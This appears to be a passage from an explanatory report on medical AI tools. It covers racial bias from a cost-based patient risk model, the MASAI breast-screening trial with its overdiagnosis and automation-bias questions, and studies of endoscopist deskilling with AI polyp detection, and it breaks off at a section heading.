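Companies rarely let outsiders examine such software, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's scores, its inputs and the patients' later records from a large academic hospital. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted each patient's total spending in the next year from one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but not race.

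The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the median score, the actual cost of care averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. These gaps were only 3 to 4 per cent, so the model was well calibrated for cost in both groups.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

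Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Poorer patients may struggle with transport, work or childcare even when insured, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor. The researchers could not say how much each possible cause contributed to the difference in cost.

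Two hypothetical patients each cost their insurer $12,000 a year. The first has three chronic illnesses, sees specialists regularly and has had a planned operation. The second has five chronic illnesses, but she lives far from the clinic and cannot easily take time off work, so she puts off appointments and ends up in the emergency department. The model correctly predicts that each will cost $12,000 again next year, so they get the same score, although the second patient is much sicker. If she saw her doctors as often as the first patient does, she might cost $20,000 and qualify for the programme. Her score is low partly because she gets too little care, which is a reason to offer her more. The model can put Black patients at a disadvantage without any information about race, because more of them are in the second patient's position.

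### Who missed out

The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider it for their other patients in the top 45 per cent. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the automatic group. To estimate what their share would have been without the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The estimated share was 46.5 per cent.

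No hospital could have reached that figure by switching to a better model, because the simulation used illnesses recorded only after the model had made its predictions. A model has to forecast those illnesses and will sometimes be wrong. The researchers' own models, described below, give a more realistic idea of what a hospital could achieve.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the algorithm's racial bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

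The study clearly shows that places went to the wrong people, but the harm to the health of those who missed out is an inference. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes improve patients' outcomes, but they did not measure what happened to the patients left out. Black patients got fewer places than a score based on illness would have given them, but more than a lottery would have, since they made up 11.9 per cent of the sample. Whether they would have been better off with no score depends on how doctors would have chosen without one, which nobody measured.

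### Changing the target

To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without using race, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back from training. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

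| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models predicted its own target best but also predicted the other targets reasonably well, so a buyer who looked only at predictive performance could have justified choosing any of them. But the model that predicted illness selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one that predicted total cost.

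After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the prediction target from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to develop the new target further for a future version of the product.

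A larger share of Black patients does not by itself show that an algorithm has improved. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) warns that forcing equal rates on different groups can harm all of them. In one set of lung cancer data, 74 per cent of Black people and 62 per cent of White people had a risk high enough to make screening worthwhile, so screening 62 per cent of each group would leave out Black people who stood to benefit. The paper favours judging algorithms by what happens to people, and agrees that cost was a poor target by that test because it sent help to healthier patients. The new target raised the share of Black patients by finding sicker people.

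Even a count of illnesses is only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Someone with six chronic conditions may already have excellent care, while regular phone calls from a nurse might greatly help someone with three. A forecast of illness therefore has the same limitation as the survival forecasts in the radiotherapy example.

### A fault in the specification

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the tool as Impact Pro, defended it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It said the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in care, which doctors could then address.

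One could object that the tool was broken because it was designed to predict cost, when the hospital wanted to find sick patients. Raji and colleagues would probably agree, since their definition of failure includes designs that do not suit their task.

The objection conflates two kinds of fault. A tool may fail to do what its developers specified, or it may do what they specified when they specified the wrong thing. The cost model had the second kind of fault, as did the chemical plant's computer, which kept the cooling water flow fixed exactly as instructed.

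*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes tools that measure the right target badly from tools aimed at the wrong target. Its example of the first kind is the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that passes through the skin. Blood oxygen is the right thing to measure, but the device performed poorly in Black patients, probably because its developers had trained it mainly on White patients. Comparing its readings with blood tests in both groups can reveal the error, and better data may fix it. The cost model would have passed the same kind of check, because it predicted cost accurately for both groups. More data would not have helped, because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, so even a perfect forecast of cost would rank them too low. In the authors' experience, choosing the wrong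 target causes bias far more often than measuring the right one badly.

The objection is partly right about the product as a whole. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the tool's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, while UnitedHealth described the model inside it as a predictor of cost. If a seller promises to rank patients by illness but delivers a ranking by cost, the product malfunctions, as the first version of the sepsis model did when judged by the clinical definition of sepsis. The model itself met its specification, so UnitedHealth's defence is accurate, but it leaves open whether a hospital should use predicted cost to decide who gets help.

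### Finding a wrong target before it does harm

Other proxies have similar weaknesses. A survey might measure diabetes by asking people whether a doctor has ever told them they have it. This counts only diagnosed cases, so a model trained on the answers will underestimate the disease in groups that seldom see a doctor. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud but used inaccurate claims as its target, and some of those were honest mistakes.

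Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as who has truly committed crimes, from those that are expensive to collect, such as detailed assessments of patients' health needs. The hospital's problem was of the second kind, and the diagnoses already in its records were enough for a large improvement.

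*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that developers can run to check for a wrong target before anyone uses a model. The developer lists acceptable outcomes, such as university grades or later employment for an admissions model, and an outcome the model should not predict, such as the applicant's race. The developer then adjusts the model's scores to fit each outcome and compares the average errors. The model passes only if the evidence shows that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. In the paper's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing the test does not prove that the target is wrong, but it gives developers a reason to reconsider it.

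A hospital could apply the same test with high cost as the forbidden outcome and several measures of illness as the acceptable ones. A model trained on cost would probably fail it. But someone would first have to suspect that cost was the wrong target, and in 2019 most of the industry considered it appropriate.

Other methods help developers choose between targets they already have. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, uses a metric based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. When the model selected high-risk patients by cost, the metric differed significantly between Black and White patients. This difference disappeared when the model selected them by chronic conditions, but racial differences remained among lower-risk patients.

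Developers who have only a proxy can sometimes do better by giving the model less information. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used data from the 2019 study to train simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some predictors could make a score both more accurate and fairer, probably because they help to predict who will receive care but reveal little about who is ill.

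These methods can't determine what a hospital should aim for, so someone has to state that aim before testing starts. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validation as a reliable measure of how much care people use. That evidence supports the model if the hospital wants to know about use, but counts against it if the hospital wants to know about need.

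### Rules on such scores

Within days of the study's publication, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes the regulators as saying the results were unlawful "whether intentional or not".

The federal rule most relevant to these tools dates from 2024 and applies to health programmes that receive federal money. Its text, in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination through such tools on the basis of race, sex, age and other characteristics. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs. HHS, the US health department, tells them to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of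 discrimination from those tools. A court removed only the rule's provisions on gender identity, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The duty to look for risky tools depends on a model's inputs, but Impact Pro's fault was that it predicted cost instead of illness. Because the tool used age and sex as inputs, a hospital would probably have had to examine it. A cost model without those inputs could misdirect help in the same way without triggering that duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

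Another federal change makes it harder to challenge an algorithm on grounds of race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Under a final rule issued in 2026, HHS no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever its intent. The case against the cost model was one of disparate impact, since the model did not use race and Obermeyer and colleagues thought the bias had arisen from reasonable choices.

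## AI in breast screening: needless treatment and accepted errors

A large randomised trial has found that radiologists who use an AI tool for breast screening find more cancers with less work. But these tools can still do harm by leading doctors to treat cancers that would never have troubled the patient. Radiologists may also look less closely where the software finds nothing.

Breast screening uses mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each set of images, because one alone would miss more cancers. The radiologists can refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. They then either recall the woman for further tests or tell her that they found nothing suspicious. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to easily keep having two read each set.

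AI can take on part of this work. In triage, the software gives each examination a risk score, which the screening programme uses to decide whether one or two radiologists should read it. The software can also mark suspicious areas for the radiologist to check. Some programmes instead use it to replace the second radiologist or as a third reader alongside both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the two radiologists did not see the AI's results. An examination with a high enough score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything.

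### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It covered 105,934 women who attended routine screening at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to display the marks only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the AI's finding was obviously wrong. A radiologist always made the final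 decision. The program worked as intended, apart from software failures that sent 342 examinations back to standard reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported which cancers the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

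| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

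With AI, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers while doing 44 per cent fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which usually makes treatment easier and more successful. Some were dangerous types, such as triple-negative cancer, of which radiologists found 16 cases with AI and 6 without it.

The trial tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and found that it did not. The rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the trial does not establish a reduction. A radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless considered the 12 per cent a clinically relevant improvement. He also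 noted that the trial tested one AI system with one type of machine in one country, that the radiologists had moderate to high experience, and that nobody had evaluated long-term outcomes. It is therefore still unknown whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that the woman would die of something else before noticing them, and some do not grow at all. Further tests can clear up a false alarm, but they will confirm an overdiagnosed cancer because it is there. The woman may then have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs she did not need. Since nobody can tell which cancers would have stayed harmless, she and her doctor will probably believe that screening saved her life.

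MASAI's figures show how large the problem could be. In the AI group, radiologists found 6.37 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and doctors diagnosed another 1.55 as interval cancers, for a total of 7.92. With standard reading, the total was 6.72 (4.96 plus 1.76). The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same amount of cancer. Yet the AI group had 1.2 more diagnoses per 1,000 women, or about 65 more in the whole trial.

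Unless these additional diagnoses are due to chance, the cancers either would have been found later without AI, in which case AI let the women start treatment earlier, or would never have been found. If half of them would never have been found, AI support led to 0.6 cases of overdiagnosis per 1,000 women screened, or about one per 1,700.

The true share could be much lower. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports on a study of more than 57,000 women in the British screening programme. The study estimated that 3.7 per cent of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. If that share applied to the additional diagnoses in MASAI, there would be one needless diagnosis for about every 22,500 women. But the British estimate covers all cancers found by screening, and the share may be higher among the small cancers that radiologists find only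 with AI.

The trial's accuracy figures cannot show whether the additional cancers needed treatment, because every confirmed cancer counts as a success. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5 per cent to about 77. The program and the radiologists would have performed exactly as the trial reports, but half of the apparent gain in sensitivity would have been of no use to patients. A pathologist's confirmation of cancer is a proxy target, as cost was in the care programmes. It is a far better proxy, but it does not distinguish harmful cancers from harmless ones.

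Many researchers worry about overdiagnosis mainly among in situ cancers, which have not broken out of the tissue where they began. In MASAI, 23 of the 76 additional cancers found at screening were in situ. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI support did not increase detection of the lowest-grade form of ductal carcinoma in situ, which is the most common type of in situ cancer. Radiologists found three of these lowest-grade cases in each group. With AI, they found 12 more high-grade cases, which would probably have become invasive. They also found nine more intermediate-grade cases, which the researchers accept might add to overdiagnosis.

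The 53 additional invasive cancers are only partly reassuring, because 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the additional cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most were small, invasive and confined to the breast. That is a reasonable guess, but a cancer that was never going to spread would also be small and confined to the breast. Commentators on the trial's interim results, quoted by medwireNews (2023), asked whether a suitably trained AI could recognise a tumour's capacity to grow and spread. Such a tool would help to reduce overdiagnosis instead of adding to it.

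Following the women through later screening rounds would provide better evidence. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the other group in later years, and the gap of 65 should shrink. If the gap remains, overdiagnosis is the likely reason. This test works only while the comparison group continues to have standard screening. If those women also switch to AI-supported reading, radiologists will find the harmless cancers in both groups, and the gap will close whether or not AI causes overdiagnosis.

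England has started a larger trial, costing £10 million, that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Meanwhile, screening services have to weigh a well-supported gain in early detection against a plausible harm that nobody has measured.

### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, including when the machine is wrong or gives no warning. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammography examinations on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve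 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

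*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that filled this gap by using a real product. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent when they worked alone to 39 per cent with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with the AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47, so the readers seem to have searched the images a little less thoroughly.

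False alarms from the AI had the opposite effect. When the AI wrongly flagged healthy women, the readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI. Readers apparently found it easier to dismiss a wrong mark than to notice a missing one.

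This experiment had only ten readers and an unusual set of cases, so it provides little evidence of how often such errors occur in practice. Other work shows that AI can also direct attention to the right place. In an experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at areas that contained real lesions.

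The MASAI radiologists also used their own judgement, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the women whom the software placed in the highest risk category. But most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and some may have had a cancer that a second radiologist would have noticed. Radiologists found 31 cases of invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI and 40 without it. This is a possible sign of missed cancers, though the difference may be due to chance. The overall rate of interval cancers suggests that any losses from having one reader were no greater than the gains from using AI, but the trial cannot identify the women whose cancers a second reader would have caught.

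### Doctors who had the evidence in front of them

In screening, a radiologist may wait years to learn that a cancer was missed on a mammogram. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would correct an AI's mistakes if they saw the results at once. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

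In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The physicians still treated 89 per cent of the patients with that label and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50.

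The physicians' own decisions made the labels look right, as happened with the self-fulfilling survival forecasts. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of them received the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left only about three of the highly sensitive patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

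This cannot explain the second experiment, in which the drug had no effect and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. They had therefore accepted the classification and the drug, although both were useless.

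These experiments are better evidence about doctors than about AI tools that work correctly, since labels that carry no information would be a malfunction in any real product. The physicians had no medical details and no real patients, and the experiments had no comparison group without labels. Vinas and colleagues also had to take participants' word that they were doctors. Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that doctors will notice an AI's errors as long as they can see what happens to their patients.

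### Why better tools can make errors harder to catch

People can reasonably check a tool less carefully when it is seldom wrong, so users of a more accurate tool may catch a smaller share of its errors. In a hypothetical programme, 1,000 women with cancer attend screening. An older AI tool misses 200 of the cancers, and radiologists who know its weaknesses find 60 per cent of these. A newer tool misses 100, but radiologists trust it more and find only 30 per cent of these.

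| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool misses | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologists find | 120 | 30 |
| Cancers nobody finds | 80 | 70 |
| Share of the tool's misses that nobody finds | 40% | 70% |

The newer tool is better for the women as a group because ten more have their cancer found. The number of undetected cancers is the number the tool misses multiplied by the share of those that radiologists also miss. Halving the tool's misses therefore reduces the total unless that share at least doubles. Here, the newer tool would do worse than the older one only if radiologists found fewer than 20 per cent of the cancers it missed.

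However, if radiologists checked the newer tool as carefully as they had checked the older one, they would find 60 of the 100 cancers it misses instead of 30. Automation bias therefore leaves 30 more women undiagnosed, and better results for other women do not help them. A programme that looks only at its overall results may accept these errors without noticing that they were avoidable.

The same arithmetic applies to the British experiment. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers and readers' sensitivity for those ten falls from 71 to 39 per cent. The readers then miss about three cancers they would have found alone. To detect more cancers overall, they need to find at least four more of the other 90 with the AI's help. MASAI's results suggest that a well-designed procedure can achieve such a net gain.

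Updates to an AI tool may also fail to improve detection of the cancers that matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on records from Norway. The share of cancers given the top score rose from 87.1 to 93.5 per cent for screen-detected cancers but stayed at about 45 per cent for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A radiologist who sees a low score from the newer version has more reason to be reassured, but the program is no better at picking out the cancers that screening missed.

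### Warnings, explanations and the order of work

Warnings seem to help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 university students classified fictional tissue samples with the help of an AI that made mistakes. Telling students about the risk of error reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. It is uncertain whether this would work for a radiologist who reads thousands of mammograms a year. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who thought the AI less reliable followed its labels about as much as the others did, so doubting a tool in general may not change what a doctor does with a particular patient.

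An AI's explanations can help doctors catch its mistakes or lead them to accept them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which an AI gave reasons for its diagnoses, and experienced doctors resisted its mistakes much better than medical students did. One of the researchers suggests that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat it as further evidence. Explanations may therefore mislead the people who most need help.

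Changing the order of work is a more direct remedy. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own view before opening the AI's output, and to write a brief note whenever they disagree with it. After a year, these notes would show where the tool fails in their own department. ScreenTrustCAD went further and withheld the AI's results from radiologists until the consensus meeting. This protects their independent judgement, but every examination still needs two human readers, so it saves much less work than triage.

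In the MASAI trial, radiologists read the images before displaying the AI's marks, but they knew its risk score throughout. The researchers showed them the score deliberately, hoping to create what they called a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists more cautious with high-risk images and reduce false alarms with low-risk ones. Detection seems to have improved as the trial went on, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust in the AI may have been one reason. Trust can therefore help radiologists find cancers the AI flags, even if it makes them more likely to miss cancers it doesn't flag.

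Adjusting the software's sensitivity involves a similar trade-off. Taib and colleagues recommend setting it to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can often dismiss a false mark. But this setting produces more marks, and in their experiment the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Tired or hurried readers might then start to ignore the marks.

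No trial has yet compared MASAI's procedure with the same software used differently, so nobody knows how much of the procedure's success came from hiding the marks, showing the scores or giving high-risk images a second reader. A hospital that buys the program but displays its marks from the start cannot assume it will get the same results. Pesapane notes that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, but that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. He attributes this partly to how radiologists read images with the software.

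## Polyp detection and the skills of the doctors who use it

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor trained to examine the body with a flexible camera) searches the lining of the large bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, doctors miss 20 to 26 per cent of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of the small or flat ones.

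Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera's video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one. Developers train the software on images in which people have marked the polyps. It cannot mark what the camera does not show, so the doctor still has to look behind every fold of the bowel.

Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI detection software and 36.7 per cent without it.

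By that measure the software works. But doctors who get used to it may find fewer adenomas when they work without it. This would be deskilling, in which a professional loses a skill by relying on a tool. Automation bias harms patients while the doctor is using the tool, whereas deskilling can also harm them when the tool is switched off.

### The Polish study

The first evidence of such an effect in real patients came from four Polish centres that introduced a detection program, ENDO-AID, in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the date determined whether the program was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and after the program was introduced. It left out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction,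 while doctors were learning to use the program. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points between the first period and the second (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers also compared the odds of finding an adenoma, which are the number of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds one divided by the number in which the doctor does not. After they adjusted for differences between the patients, including age and sex, the odds in the second period were 0.69 times those in the first (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

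At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145. The other 39 patients may have gone home with an adenoma that their doctor would once have removed. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Nobody followed the patients to see who later developed cancer.

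Detection was also lower with AI than it had been before AI was introduced, though this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the software made up for only part of the loss, and patients were worse off even when doctors used it. But lower rates both with and without AI could also mean that something else reduced detection throughout the second period.

### Other explanations for the fall

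On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors who had less time or were more tired might have found fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not check this.

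The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and an outside researcher told Michigan Public (2025) that age might explain the result. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger patients. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients into those two groups, so the adjustment didn't account for age differences within each group. But the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas.

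Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether chance alone decided which patients in the second period had a colonoscopy without AI. If the clinics tended to book higher-risk patients on AI days, the patients examined without AI would have had fewer adenomas to find. The reason for the examination might have revealed such a pattern, but it was unknown for more than a third of patients.

Some of the fall may also be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, by 8 points from 29 per cent and by 12 points from 40 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possibility. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of one another, so there was no centre without AI to compare them with.

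The journal later printed several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. The fall is large enough to justify such trials, but the study cannot show that AI caused it.

### Studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had the software. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. However, doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software.

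In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) used the same data to suggest a different danger, that the software's boxes distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. Doctors working without the software had found more large adenomas, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those using it.

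In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team pointed out that the numbers were small. Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The reply also gives the high-grade adenomas as 4.6 per cent without AI and 3.0 per cent with it, which makes the difference look bigger than it is. These percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, and the software raises that total by finding many small ones. As shares of patients, the figures are 3.4 and 3.1 per cent.

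The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, because chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 25 times. But the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, and doctors can usually see a tumour that size without help. The Japanese team therefore thinks the two groups of patients still differed in some way after matching, which is the more likely explanation.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

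| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced group, because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also provides no evidence on polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors may be most likely to miss if they search less carefully.

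Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies. He and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But the Japanese doctors also switched back and forth, apparently without a decline, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software and may never have come to rely on it.

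### How much the software helps

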